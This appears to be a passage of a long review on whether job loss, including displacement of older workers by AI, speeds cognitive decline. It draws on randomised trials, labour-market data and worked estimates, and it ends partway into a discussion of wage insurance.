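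In 2007, Taylor, Kennedy and colleagues reported on 118 pilots aged 40 to 69 who flew a simulator every year for three years. Older pilots did worse at the start, but their scores declined less than those of younger pilots, partly because the older pilots improved more at avoiding other aircraft. Pilots with more advanced qualifications performed better and declined less.

These results are encouraging, but older workers in general would probably do less well. Pilots and controllers have to pass medical checks, and those who struggle tend to leave. Participants in both studies were also actively flying or directing aircraft, which keeps the mind busier than waiting for a machine to fail. Experience may help less with monitoring than with making decisions.

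Knowledge gained over years of doing the job protects older workers. If automation lets that knowledge fade, older supervisors could lose more than younger ones, who can rely on quicker thinking. No study cited here tests this directly. In the Polish study, doctors with more years of experience did not find significantly more or fewer adenomas, but the study included too few doctors to show whether older ones lost more skill.

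### Would layoffs weaken oversight?

Displaced workers no longer supervise anything, so even if losing a job speeds up their cognitive aging, this can't directly weaken oversight of automated systems. Any harm to oversight has to come from the loss of their experience, from employers training fewer people, or from the remaining workers getting less practice.

These effects may take years to appear. Suppose an insurer has 100 adjusters, half of whom have at least ten years' experience. It lays off the other half and stops hiring. The remaining staff are more experienced on average, so oversight may seem to improve. If three of them retire each year, 20 are left after ten years. If the insurer then starts training recruits, the last experienced adjuster will retire more than three years before any recruit has ten years' experience.

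Many of the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would lack those skills. An employer that lays off its most experienced staff first, perhaps because they cost the most, would lose those skills much sooner.

Researchers have studied the effect of less practice more directly than any other part of this argument. The evidence that it weakens skills is fairly good for pilots' thinking skills and mixed for doctors. The pilots and doctors studied used automation in their ordinary work, and their colleagues had not been laid off.

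It is less clear whether a shortage of trainees would weaken oversight. Shen and Tamkin found that people learn less, particularly about finding errors, when AI helps them with a short, unfamiliar task, but nobody has followed such learners until they became supervisors. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to study. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people, but they show how people use existing skills rather than whether they gain new ones. Learning can be measured in controlled experiments, but only in small groups.

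There seems to be no direct evidence on the effect of losing experienced people. None of the studies described here compares how many AI errors a team catches before and after layoffs. An employer could measure this by planting known mistakes in the AI's work and counting how many the staff catch as the team shrinks.

Employers may be able to recover some of the lost experience for a time by rehiring displaced workers. Freise and colleagues found that unemployment hardly changed people's memory scores, so an insurance adjuster rehired after two years has probably kept most of the general ability the job needs. The adjuster may be rusty and unfamiliar with the new software, but should still need far less training than a beginner. Rehiring becomes less likely as the years pass, because many displaced workers in their fifties and sixties retire or settle into other work.

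## Randomised trials of paid work, cash and mental activity

Researchers can randomly assign people to get a job offer, money without work or, for older people, a demanding activity, though they can't randomly assign job loss. Random assignment should make the groups similar in schooling, health and ability at the start, so existing differences between people are less likely to explain the results than in studies of work histories. Most of these trials are short, however, and they add an activity to people's lives rather than removing one as a layoff does.

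### A job compared with cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant trial, which recruited 745 people aged 18 to 45 in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. None had worked in the previous two weeks. The refugees, who fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, have no legal right to work in Bangladesh, and paid work in the camps is scarce.

The researchers randomly divided 149 blocks of the camps into three groups for eight weeks. In 83 blocks, participants received a job. On about three days a week, they walked around their block four times and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing by making marks under pictures. The work took about two and a half hours a day and paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. Participants in another 33 blocks got the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and those in the last 33 got 50 taka for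 the same survey.

Comparing the job group with the cash group separates the effect of work from the effect of its pay. The table shows how much better each group did than the people who got 50 taka. The indexes combine standardised scores, so 0.2 is roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Outcome | Job | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing after eight weeks | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| Memory and arithmetic after eight weeks | +0.23 | +0.07 |
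| Wellbeing six weeks after the job ended | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| Arithmetic six weeks after the job ended | +0.04 | +0.10 |

In the cognitive test at eight weeks, people repeated strings of digits forwards and backwards and did two sums. The job group scored 0.16 higher than the cash group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Because the job required no reading or mathematics, Hussam and colleagues suggest that people did better because they were less depressed. Depression fell by 0.24 SD in the job group and hardly at all in the cash group. But keeping count of 15 people four times a day is itself a mental exercise. Many participants made mistakes in the first weeks, but only about 5% did from the third week on. The trial can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better mood.

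The cognitive gain may also have been brief. Six weeks after the job ended, neither group was clearly better at arithmetic, although the former workers still reported higher wellbeing. This second test left out the digit strings, so an improvement in memory could have lasted undetected. Still, a benefit that appears within two months and may be gone six weeks later looks more like better concentration than slower aging.

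The camps are also a very unusual place to test the value of a job. About 78% of the participants met the criteria for depression at the start, and they spent two or three hours completely idle on a typical day. Almost any organised activity might help in those conditions. People who lose a job elsewhere usually have more to do.

### Money without work

Cash had little measured effect on cognition in the camps, but the trial doesn't rule out a benefit, because the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.24. The payments totalled only about $42 over eight weeks, though this at least doubled what many of the refugees could spend.

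A much larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?* that stress and mental health improved in the first year but not after that. Physical health did not improve on either questionnaires or blood tests. The health results cover mood, illness and medical care but not memory, and the participants, aged 21 to 40, were too young for the trial to show much about cognitive aging.

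It is therefore unknown whether replacing a displaced worker's income would protect their memory. The American result is a reason to doubt that money alone would have a large effect on memory by improving health, at least within three years.

### Volunteering in schools

Experience Corps is the closest thing to a part-time job that researchers have tested in older people. In this American programme, people aged 60 and over spent 15 hours a week in elementary schools for two school years, helping children with reading and mathematics and working in the library. They had a timetable, colleagues, and a walk to and from the school. The Baltimore trial had 702 participants, 91% of whom were African American (Carlson and Rebok, 2019, *The Impact of Meaningful Volunteer Engagement in Aging Adults*). *The Role of Education and Intellectual Activity on Cognition* adds that participants first had to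 pass tests of general cognition and reading, and that the comparison group took part in a low-activity programme.

Carlson and Rebok report that people who volunteered more had greater cognitive benefits, but they don't give the size of the benefit in their summary. The trial also didn't randomly assign the number of hours. Suppose volunteering has no effect, but volunteers who fall ill cut back to five hours a week and their scores drop by 0.3 SD, while healthy volunteers keep doing 15 hours and their scores stay the same. Volunteers with longer hours would then have better cognition, but only because they stayed healthy. The reliable comparison is between everyone assigned to volunteer and everyone else in the trial.

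Papers differ in how they describe the evidence that volunteering improves cognition. *Study protocol of the 'HEAL-HOA' dual randomized controlled trial*, the plan for a newer trial of volunteering, credits Experience Corps with improving memory, verbal learning and executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and ignore distractions). But *Is volunteering a public health intervention?*, a systematic review, found only one randomised trial in which volunteering significantly improved cognition. *Let's Play Cards*, a report on a trial of card games, notes that the benefits of Experience Corps appeared in people whose cognition was impaired at the start. If so, both descriptions could be right, because a benefit limited to those people would be hard to detect in the average for all participants.

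Brain scans add little to this. *Social Volunteering in Aging Adults Increases Regions of the Amygdala* (Carlson, 2020) found that, among 112 randomised participants, volunteering enlarged parts of a brain region involved in emotional memory. However, a larger brain region doesn't necessarily mean a better memory.

### Does practice improve other abilities?

People get better at whatever they practise. For cognitive aging, it matters more whether they also improve at tasks they haven't practised, which psychologists call transfer. A displaced clerk who does number puzzles every morning will get better at them, but that offers little protection against cognitive decline if nothing else improves.

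The ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) is the largest test of cognitive training in healthy older people. It enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training or to no training (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*). One group learned techniques for memorising information, and another practised finding the pattern in a series. The third did speed training, picking out objects that appeared on a computer screen for less and less time. Each kind of training took up to ten sessions of about an hour, over five or six weeks.

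Immediately after the training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had clearly improved at what they had practised. The gains in speed and reasoning were still present ten years later, but they did not extend to other abilities. According to *Cognitive interventions for memory and psychological well-being in aging and dementias*, memory training did not improve speed or reasoning. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), two of whom work on ACTIVE, concede in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* that such training usually improves neither untrained abilities nor everyday functioning.

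One result seems to contradict this. *Alzheimer's disease prevention*, a review, reports that after ten years all the trained groups had declined less than the untrained group in daily activities, such as managing money. However, people rated their own difficulties and knew whether they had been trained, so some trained people may have rated themselves more favourably.

The comparison group affects all such results. In the card game trial, the benefit of training looked larger when the trained group was compared with people on a waiting list than with people who did another activity. All three groups also improved on a reasoning test, probably because they had seen it before. The untrained group in ACTIVE had no contact with trainers, so any benefit from attention or high expectations would count as a benefit of the training.

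The Synapse project in Dallas, Texas, is the best evidence that learning something demanding can improve other abilities. Park and colleagues randomly assigned 221 people aged 60 to 90 to learn digital photography, quilting or both for three months, or to one of two comparison groups. One comparison group met to socialise, and the other stayed at home with undemanding pastimes such as listening to music. The courses took 15 hours a week, or 180 hours in total, according to *A meta-analysis of behaviour change techniques in social interventions*.

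Memory improved more among the people learning skills than in the two comparison groups, although nobody in the project practised memory tests. One comparison group had plenty of company, so company alone probably doesn't explain the gain. *Multi-domain training in healthy old age* compares each course with pastimes done at home. Photography had a medium effect on memory (by convention, about half an SD) and a small effect on visual and spatial ability. Quilting had no effect on any ability tested, and people who did both courses made small gains in memory and speed.

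That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that any demanding hobby helps. Perhaps photography was harder, because people had to learn to use a camera and editing software, whereas some of the quilters may have already known how to sew. But the groups were small, and only four of the 12 comparisons (three courses, four abilities) favoured the course. The memory gain is encouraging, but the evidence for a difference between photography and quilting is too weak to support a theory.

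### Speed training and dementia

Twenty years after ACTIVE began, Coe, Miller and colleagues used insurance records to find out which of 2,021 participants had been diagnosed with dementia. Their average age at the start was 73.6. Some had also received extra training, with up to four sessions about one year after the first course and up to four about three years after it.

| Group | Share with a dementia diagnosis | Hazard ratio compared with no training (margin of error) |
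|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | |
| Memory training | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training, everyone | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training with extra sessions | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| Speed training without extra sessions | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |

The hazard ratio of 0.75 for speed training with extra sessions means a 25% lower rate of diagnosis. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the research, reported that figure in its announcement, *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026). It is the study's most favourable figure. Speed training as a whole made no clear difference, and memory training did about as well.

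The comparison behind the 25% figure is also not fully randomised. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could get extra ones, whereas the untrained group includes people who would have dropped out. Dropping out predicts poorer health later. Across all three kinds of training, 52% of those who missed several sessions later had a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who completed the course.

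A fairer test includes only people who completed speed training, because the researchers randomly chose which of them would get extra sessions. The hazard ratio is then 0.81 (confidence interval 0.66 to 1.00), which is on the edge of statistical significance. The team's preregistered plan left out the analysis of extra sessions. Coe, Miller and colleagues call the omission an oversight and point out that the sessions were part of the trial from the beginning. One of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training software.

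If the effect is real, it would be worth having. Suppose that the rate of dementia diagnosis doubles with every five years of age. A hazard ratio of 0.81 would then correspond to a delay of:

5 × log₂(1 / 0.81) = 1.5 years

That is a surprisingly large effect for little more than 20 hours of practice, about half a full-time working week. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports that an earlier analysis, after ten years, also found less dementia in the speed group (hazard ratio 0.71). But that result was only just significant (p = 0.049), and it isn't an independent confirmation because it comes from the same participants. A new trial of speed training would be much more convincing than further analysis of this one.

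### Exercise, diet and mental activity together

*Structured vs Self-Guided Multidomain Lifestyle Interventions for Global Cognitive Function* (Baker, Espeland and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the U.S. POINTER trial, which tested changing several habits at once. The trial enrolled 2,111 inactive Americans aged 60 to 79 with poor diets and other risks for cognitive decline. For two years, half followed a structured programme in which they exercised several times a week, ate a diet rich in vegetables and berries, did computer exercises three times a week and attended 38 group meetings. The other half attended six meetings and chose their own changes.

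Overall cognition improved by 0.243 SD a year in the structured group and 0.213 SD in the self-guided group. The difference was 0.029 SD a year, or about 0.06 SD over the trial. Since every participant received some help, nobody knows how much either group gained compared with doing nothing. Much of the improvement may have come from taking the same tests repeatedly.

The structured programme improved executive function, but its effect on memory was close to zero (0.009 SD a year). This matters for displaced workers because memory for words is the ability that researchers most often find harmed after retirement. The programme's overall benefit is about as large as the yearly loss that Arnhold found among retired European men, but subtracting one from the other would be a mistake because they concern different abilities.

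Similar trials have had mixed results. U.S. POINTER followed the example of a Finnish trial of 1,260 people, which *The path to treating multiple-etiology dementia* considers the strongest evidence for this approach. A Latin American trial found a larger benefit from a structured programme, 0.11 SD a year, according to *Alzheimer's disease as a multilevel pathological network*. But *The best treatment is prevention* describes a ten-year American trial of 3,802 overweight people with diabetes in which help with diet and exercise made no difference. At the end, 1.8% of each group had dementia and about 6.5% had mild cognitive impairment. The programme included no mental training, so the result doesn't show that mental activity is useless, but it does suggest that better habits alone may not be enough.

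### Evidence for the use-it-or-lose-it hypothesis

The trials show that people over 60 can improve particular abilities with practice, and that learning a demanding skill may improve memory. This is a weaker claim than the use-it-or-lose-it hypothesis, which concerns how fast people decline.

A test at the end of a course can't show whether the course raised people's scores once or also slowed their later decline. The ACTIVE trial followed people for ten years, but its lasting gains in speed and reasoning could reflect a one-time gain that persisted while people declined at the usual rate. A delay in dementia diagnosis wouldn't show that decline had slowed either, because a one-time gain alone would delay diagnosis.

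Adding activity is also different from removing it. Extra practice might help a retiree who watches television all afternoon, while losing a job might do little harm to someone who reads and looks after grandchildren. The trials make it more plausible that losing mental stimulation harms cognition, but they don't show that it does.

### Could other activities replace a job?

No trial described here compared a paid job with an equally demanding unpaid activity. To make that comparison, the Rohingya trial would have needed a fourth group that recorded the neighbours' activities without pay. After the eight weeks, about 70% of the workers said they would do another week unpaid, so they evidently valued something about the work besides the wages.

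It is less clear what participants valued about the job. Hussam and colleagues found no sign that the benefit came from extra conversation, a fixed timetable or less idle time. The job did seem to make people, particularly men, feel more valuable to their families. If the benefit comes from that feeling, a displaced worker might get it from helping children to read or caring for a relative, but might not get it from a photography course.

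The amount of activity probably matters too. U.S. POINTER assigned roughly four hours a week of exercise and computer training, and ACTIVE about 20 hours in all. Experience Corps and Synapse each took up 15 hours a week, less than half of a full-time job. Few people would do that much without a course to attend. Hussam and colleagues similarly note that the refugees could have set themselves a task like counting the neighbours at any time but had not.

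A few minutes a day of brain training is a poor substitute for work. A regular commitment that is difficult, new and useful to someone else is more likely to work as one, although the evidence is limited to one small trial of learning new skills and unclear results from volunteering. In a trial among older adults at risk of dementia, Küster, Fissler and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive change is more positively associated with an active lifestyle*, also found that changes in cognition were more closely linked to how active people were in daily life than to training. However, the trial did not randomly assign people to an active life, and those who were already declining may have done less.

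### Why a worker of 55 may respond differently

Most people in these trials were retired or old enough to retire. The average age was 68 in U.S. POINTER, about 74 in the ACTIVE follow-up, and 67 among the school volunteers in *Effect of the Baltimore Experience Corps Intervention on Memory* (Moored, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). ACTIVE found no clear difference in benefit between people who started at 65 and at 80, but it included nobody under 65. At 55, decline is slower and dementia is rare, so a trial would need many more people or years to detect the same protection.

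The participants were also unusually willing. The U.S. POINTER team contacted about 1.7 million people, and only 1% responded. After further screening, the trial enrolled about one in 800 of the people contacted, and 70% of participants had a college degree. The researchers also excluded anyone who had recently had major depression, one of the more likely consequences of a layoff. Attendance at the group meetings was above 90%, but laid-off workers with depression might stop attending.

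Volunteering 15 hours a week at a school is harder for a displaced worker of 55 than for a retiree, because the worker usually needs a new job and would have less time for applications, retraining and temporary work. The worker may also be too worried about the mortgage to concentrate on learning photography.

However, some displaced workers might gain more than these volunteers did. In U.S. POINTER, the structured programme helped people who started with below-average scores by 0.054 SD a year and made almost no difference to the rest (0.004 SD). If low scores after a layoff partly reflect low mood and having little to do, displaced workers may have more to recover. The Rohingya trial is the only one here that tested this in working-age people without jobs, and a few hours of simple work a week raised their scores, at least for a time.

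## AI and older workers' jobs: the data so far and a worked estimate

How much cognitive harm AI does by displacing older workers depends first on how many it displaces. In the United States, where most of the data come from, that number still seemed small in mid-2026. Young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI have fared worse, but people over 55 in those occupations have also begun to leave work more often.

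### More exits from work after 55

*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a study from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, used the survey behind the official American unemployment rate to check whether workers aged 55 and over were still working a year later. It scored each worker's occupation from 0 to 100 for how well AI can do its tasks, though a high score doesn't mean that AI will eliminate the job. The score, from Tufts University, is a weighted average of three measures: the share of tasks that a language model could speed up by more than half, the share suited to machine learning, and how far AI can match the human abilities that the job requires. Programmers and data scientists have some of the highest scores, and painters and hospital orderlies some of the lowest, according to The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early*.

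People in exposed occupations have long stayed in work later than others, because their jobs tend to be better paid and less physical. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed workers today could therefore hide any harm from AI. The study instead estimated two effects of exposure, one for the whole period since 2014 and an additional one for people first interviewed after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In simplified form:

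chance of having stopped work a year later = exposure + exposure after the launch + personal and job characteristics

The first exposure term measures the advantage desk jobs had before the launch, and the second measures how much that advantage changed afterward. Most of the advantage disappeared. The increase was in unemployed people, who were still looking for a job, not in people who had left the labour force.

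| Occupation | Predicted to stop work within a year, before the launch | After the launch | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% | 0.2 |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% | 2.2 |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% | 2.4 |

The programmers' rate rose by more than a quarter, though they still leave work less often than painters. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher, the economist who did the study, wrote in a column for the Center for Retirement Research that the predicted rise for occupations with moderate exposure was 9% to 16%.

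These figures are predictions from a model, not counts of programmers and accountants who left. The model assumes that exits rise with exposure in the same way in every occupation, so even if AI had pushed out many older programmers and no accountants, the model would still predict a rise for both. The survey followed up at a single point a year later, so some of those out of work then may have found a job the following month.

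### Why the timing does not prove that AI was the cause

ChatGPT launched eight months after American interest rates began to rise, and higher rates may also have hurt the occupations exposed to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment benefit records to show that the risk of unemployment in these occupations started rising in early 2022. The risk levelled off after the launch, when AI would have been expected to start raising it.

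Frank and colleagues also found that exposure to AI seemed to raise unemployment considerably after the launch, but the effect almost vanished once they allowed exposed occupations to react more strongly to interest rates than others do. The Boston College study also compares outcomes before and after the launch, so it could be attributing the effects of interest rates to AI too. It left out people first interviewed in the year before the launch, so it can't show exactly when exits began to rise.

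Sanzenbacher names two other possible distortions. Some exposed workers may have lost their jobs because of cuts to government research funding, which would exaggerate the effect of AI. The boom in AI start-ups may have created jobs for some of the same people, which would hide part of the effect.

ChatGPT's launch date is also a poor test because most of AI's effect on jobs could come years later. Frank and colleagues point out that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI is driving older people out of work, their exits should have risen faster in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023. The Boston College study gives one average for the whole period after the launch, but a breakdown by year would be more informative.

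The evidence on interest rates does not rule out AI as a cause either. The benefit records end in October 2025, combine all ages and sort occupations into only 22 broad groups, so they could easily fail to show a rise of two percentage points among older programmers. In a few states, including California and Washington, unemployment in computing jobs did rise after the launch.

### Larger losses among young entrants

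The clearest change is among people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed 40% of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10%. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have grown from 100 to 110 instead of shrinking to 89:

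89 / 110 = 0.81, or 19% below where it would have been

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates are therefore a less convincing explanation for the shortfall among the young than for the rise in unemployment in 2022. However, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to nine when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused these patterns.

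Older workers show no such gap. Among people aged 50 and over, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 0.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error of nearly six points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their work, employment of people over 40 rose.

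Employers seem to have cut jobs for the young by hiring less, not by dismissing more people. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell at all ages and all levels of exposure to AI. More older people could still have left work, because fewer workers resign to take another job when hiring is slow. Total separations can therefore fall even if more of the people who leave become unemployed. The ADP sample also includes only firms that stayed in it throughout, so it misses workers whose employer closed.

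California's unemployment claims suggest that any displacement by AI is still limited to certain groups. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in claims from workers in exposed occupations up to May 2026, and no large difference by age. But monthly claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the technology industry, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

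Hyman and colleagues checked that their method could detect AI layoffs by testing it on six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for job cuts. Unemployment claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the people affected filed within ten weeks. Older workers who retire after a layoff never appear in such data, so a small effect on them could go unnoticed.

Employers' explanations are less reliable. They cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). But a company that hired too many people has a reason to blame AI rather than admit its mistake.

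The evidence so far is consistent with a small increase in exits among older people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI may be partly responsible. If employers continue to adjust to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, many people now in their fifties may retire before AI displaces them.

### Finding another job after 55

Older workers who lose their jobs take longer to find another. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, a chapter for the Pension Research Council at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated job-finding rates for American men from 2010 to 2019. Unemployed graduates under 35 took just under three months on average to find work, and those aged 55 to 69 took about two months longer. Employed older men also changed employer, industry and occupation less often, perhaps because they had reached the top of their field or because their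 skills were harder to use elsewhere.

The newest official figures show a similar gap between age groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million Americans were displaced between 2023 and 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had a job again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64.

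Many of the others had stopped looking for work. In the previous survey, from January 2024, 28.6% of displaced workers aged 55 to 64 had left the labour force, compared with 8.8% of those aged 25 to 54 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Long-tenured displaced workers by age, sex, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*). By 2026 the share of older men who had left had fallen 17 percentage points to 19.6%, but the re-employment rate for the whole age group had hardly changed.

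A new job often pays less than the one it replaces. Among people of all ages who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The mental demands of the new jobs would matter more for cognition than pay, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't record them.

Workers from AI-exposed jobs seem to have a harder time than other displaced workers. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of more than 15,000 Americans who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost an exposed job since 2025 took about a month longer to find work. The delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Workers in this recent exposed group were also about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. However, the latest interviews were in January 2026, when few of them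 could have been out of work for a full year.

Even at the highest yearly loss found in the better pension studies, 0.13 SD, an extra five weeks without work would lower cognitive ability by only about 0.01 SD (0.13 × 5 / 52). Workers who never find another job are the greater concern.

More optimistically, Pizzinelli and Tavares also find that at any level of education, older people more often work in occupations where AI is likely to assist rather than replace them. AI can help with the work of legal assistants, lawyers and judges, but clients and courts will probably want a person to remain responsible for what lawyers and judges do. Older workers in such occupations will benefit only if they learn to use AI.

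### A worked estimate for programmers

None of these sources measured cognition. A rough estimate of the harm has to combine their figures with the yearly losses from studies of retirement, using the following assumptions:

- AI caused the whole rise in exits among older programmers, or 2.4 more exits a year for every 100 people.
- Each of these people stops working three years earlier than they would have and doesn't work again in that time.
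- Each year out of work lowers their cognitive score by 0.06 SD, as Mazzonna and Peracchi found for European retirees, or by 0.13 SD, as in the German study of women.
- The loss builds up evenly, and programmers who keep working lose nothing.

The loss for each person who leaves is then:

3 × 0.06 = 0.18 SD

3 × 0.13 = 0.39 SD

On the word recall test, that is between 0.6 and 1.3 words out of 20. The average for all older programmers falls much less, because 97.6 of every 100 are unaffected:

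0.024 × 0.18 = 0.004 SD

0.024 × 0.39 = 0.009 SD

No survey could detect a change that small. But 2.4 in 100 is a yearly rate, so more people would leave early the next year. Suppose the higher rate lasts ten years and nobody returns to work. Among 100 programmers aged 55 at the start, additional exits fall from 2.4 in the first year to 0.8 in the tenth, because fewer people are left to lose their jobs. These exits total about 15 over the ten years. The average loss among the original 100 is then between 0.03 SD (0.15 × 0.18) and 0.06 SD (0.15 × 0.39).

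This estimate is probably too high, because AI may have caused only part of the rise and more than half of displaced workers in their late fifties and early sixties find another job. If AI caused half the additional exits and half of those people soon found similar work, the ten-year figure would fall to about 0.01 SD.

### If employment fell by ten points

Only a much larger shock could affect the cognition of a whole generation. If AI lowered employment among people aged 51 to 64 by ten percentage points, far more than anything in the data so far, the estimated effect on cognition would depend heavily on which earlier research applies.

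| Basis for the estimate | Loss per person who stops work | Average loss in the age group |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for unemployed Europeans | No clear loss | About 0 |
| Largest loss consistent with European workplace closures | 0.15 SD | 0.015 SD |
| Three years out of work at 0.06 SD a year | 0.18 SD | 0.02 SD |
| Three years out of work at 0.13 SD a year | 0.39 SD | 0.04 SD |
| American local job losses, from Kouchekinia and colleagues | Uncertain, because others may also lose | 0.11 SD |

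The last figure is the published result, an average of 0.1 SD for a nine-point change in employment, scaled to a ten-point change (0.1 × 10 / 9 = 0.11). It covers only men and may include harm to people who kept their jobs, so it isn't directly comparable with the rows above it.

An average loss of a few hundredths of a standard deviation seems the most reasonable guess. It allows for the losses found after retirement without relying on the American result, which nobody has yet replicated. Zero is also plausible, because the European study followed people who had lost their jobs, while the yearly rates come from retirees.

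Small averages can still affect many people. Suppose that 10% of people who keep working score below some threshold for impairment, and that scores follow a normal distribution. Among people who lose 0.39 SD, the share below the threshold would be 18.6%. If one person in ten has such a loss, the share in the whole age group is:

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 18.6% = 10.9%

That is nine additional people per 1,000. A loss of 0.18 SD would add about four per 1,000, and a loss of 0.11 SD for everyone would add about 21. Most of these people would not have dementia.

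### What could make AI displacement different

AI mainly affects office workers, who have more education and money than most of the people in earlier studies of layoffs. In the Boston College data, workers over 55 with above-average exposure to AI earned about $1,410 a week, compared with $869 for the rest, according to The Next Web. Savings should protect some of the more exposed workers from severe financial strain. Educated people also tend to start with higher cognitive scores, so the same cognitive decline is less likely to make daily life difficult.

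They may still lose just as much ability. Newswise reports that the simulation by Hale, Bijlsma and Lorenti suggested that working until 67 slows cognitive decline regardless of education or occupation. Women may also make up a larger share of those affected than in past waves of automation because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, they work in more exposed occupations on average. The German estimate, which is based only on women, may therefore be more relevant than the American one.

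A more serious difference would be the permanent loss of an occupation. An accountant whose firm closes can normally apply to another, but that won't help if AI does the same work everywhere. In past waves of technological change, workers who had spent less time in the job they lost did better afterwards, and Lichtenberg reports Goldman's explanation that their skills were less specific to one occupation.

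The decline of American manufacturing affected men differently depending on their age. Pizzinelli and Tavares followed men born between 1935 and 1944, who were in mid-career in 1980. By 2000, the share working in manufacturing had fallen by more than seven percentage points, and the share in lower-paid industries had risen by about nine. Men born 20 years later mostly moved into better-paid industries, since many had not yet chosen a career in 1980. These figures cover only men who were still working, so they leave out those who never found another job.

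The estimate would be considerably larger if people stopped working eight years early instead of three. Each would then lose between 0.48 SD (8 × 0.06) and 1.04 SD (8 × 0.13), and a ten-percentage-point fall in employment would lower the average by 0.05 to 0.10 SD. The upper figure is close to the American estimate for local job losses, but the German women's yearly loss may not continue for eight years.

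AI could also displace workers in many areas at once. When one town's factory closes, some people can move or commute to places that are still hiring, but this would be harder if every city needed fewer accountants. Researchers couldn't easily measure the resulting harm, because the American method compares areas that lose jobs with areas that don't, and there would be no difference if all areas lost jobs equally. But being out of work may be less distressing when it is common, as it was among the Irish women who lost their jobs when they married.

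Earlier recessions and factory closures also made the affected places poorer, but AI could raise national income even as it displaces workers. Pizzinelli and Tavares note that growth from AI could increase income from shares, though much of it would go to already wealthy people. If governments spread the gains more widely, displaced workers might avoid the debt and lost medical care that often follow a layoff, and some might be glad to stop working. But money alone may not protect memory, which got worse in rural China after the new pension began.

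## What the evidence supports as policy

Policies can protect displaced workers' cognition only indirectly, for example by changing whether those workers have jobs, how much money they have or how they spend the day. Economists have measured the effects of many programmes on employment and earnings, but hardly any of their studies tested participants' memory. The main exception is research on pension ages. For other policies, any cognitive benefit is a guess based on studies of retirement and unemployment, whose findings conflict.

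### Wage insurance

Wage insurance makes lower-paid jobs more attractive to displaced workers by temporarily covering part of the difference between their old and new wages. Without it, an accountant who used to earn $1,000 a week may turn down a job that pays $700 and still be looking a year later. An American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid people aged 50 and over up to half the difference for up to two years, which would be up to $150 a week for this accountant.

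Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The two groups should be alike in most ways, but Americans can get disability benefits more easily from 50, which leads some to stop working. To remove this effect, the researchers made the same comparison among workers the government had refused entry to the trade scheme, and subtracted that difference. For example, if employment were 8 percentage points higher just above age 50 among approved workers and 2 points lower among refused ones, the effect of wage insurance would be 10 points.

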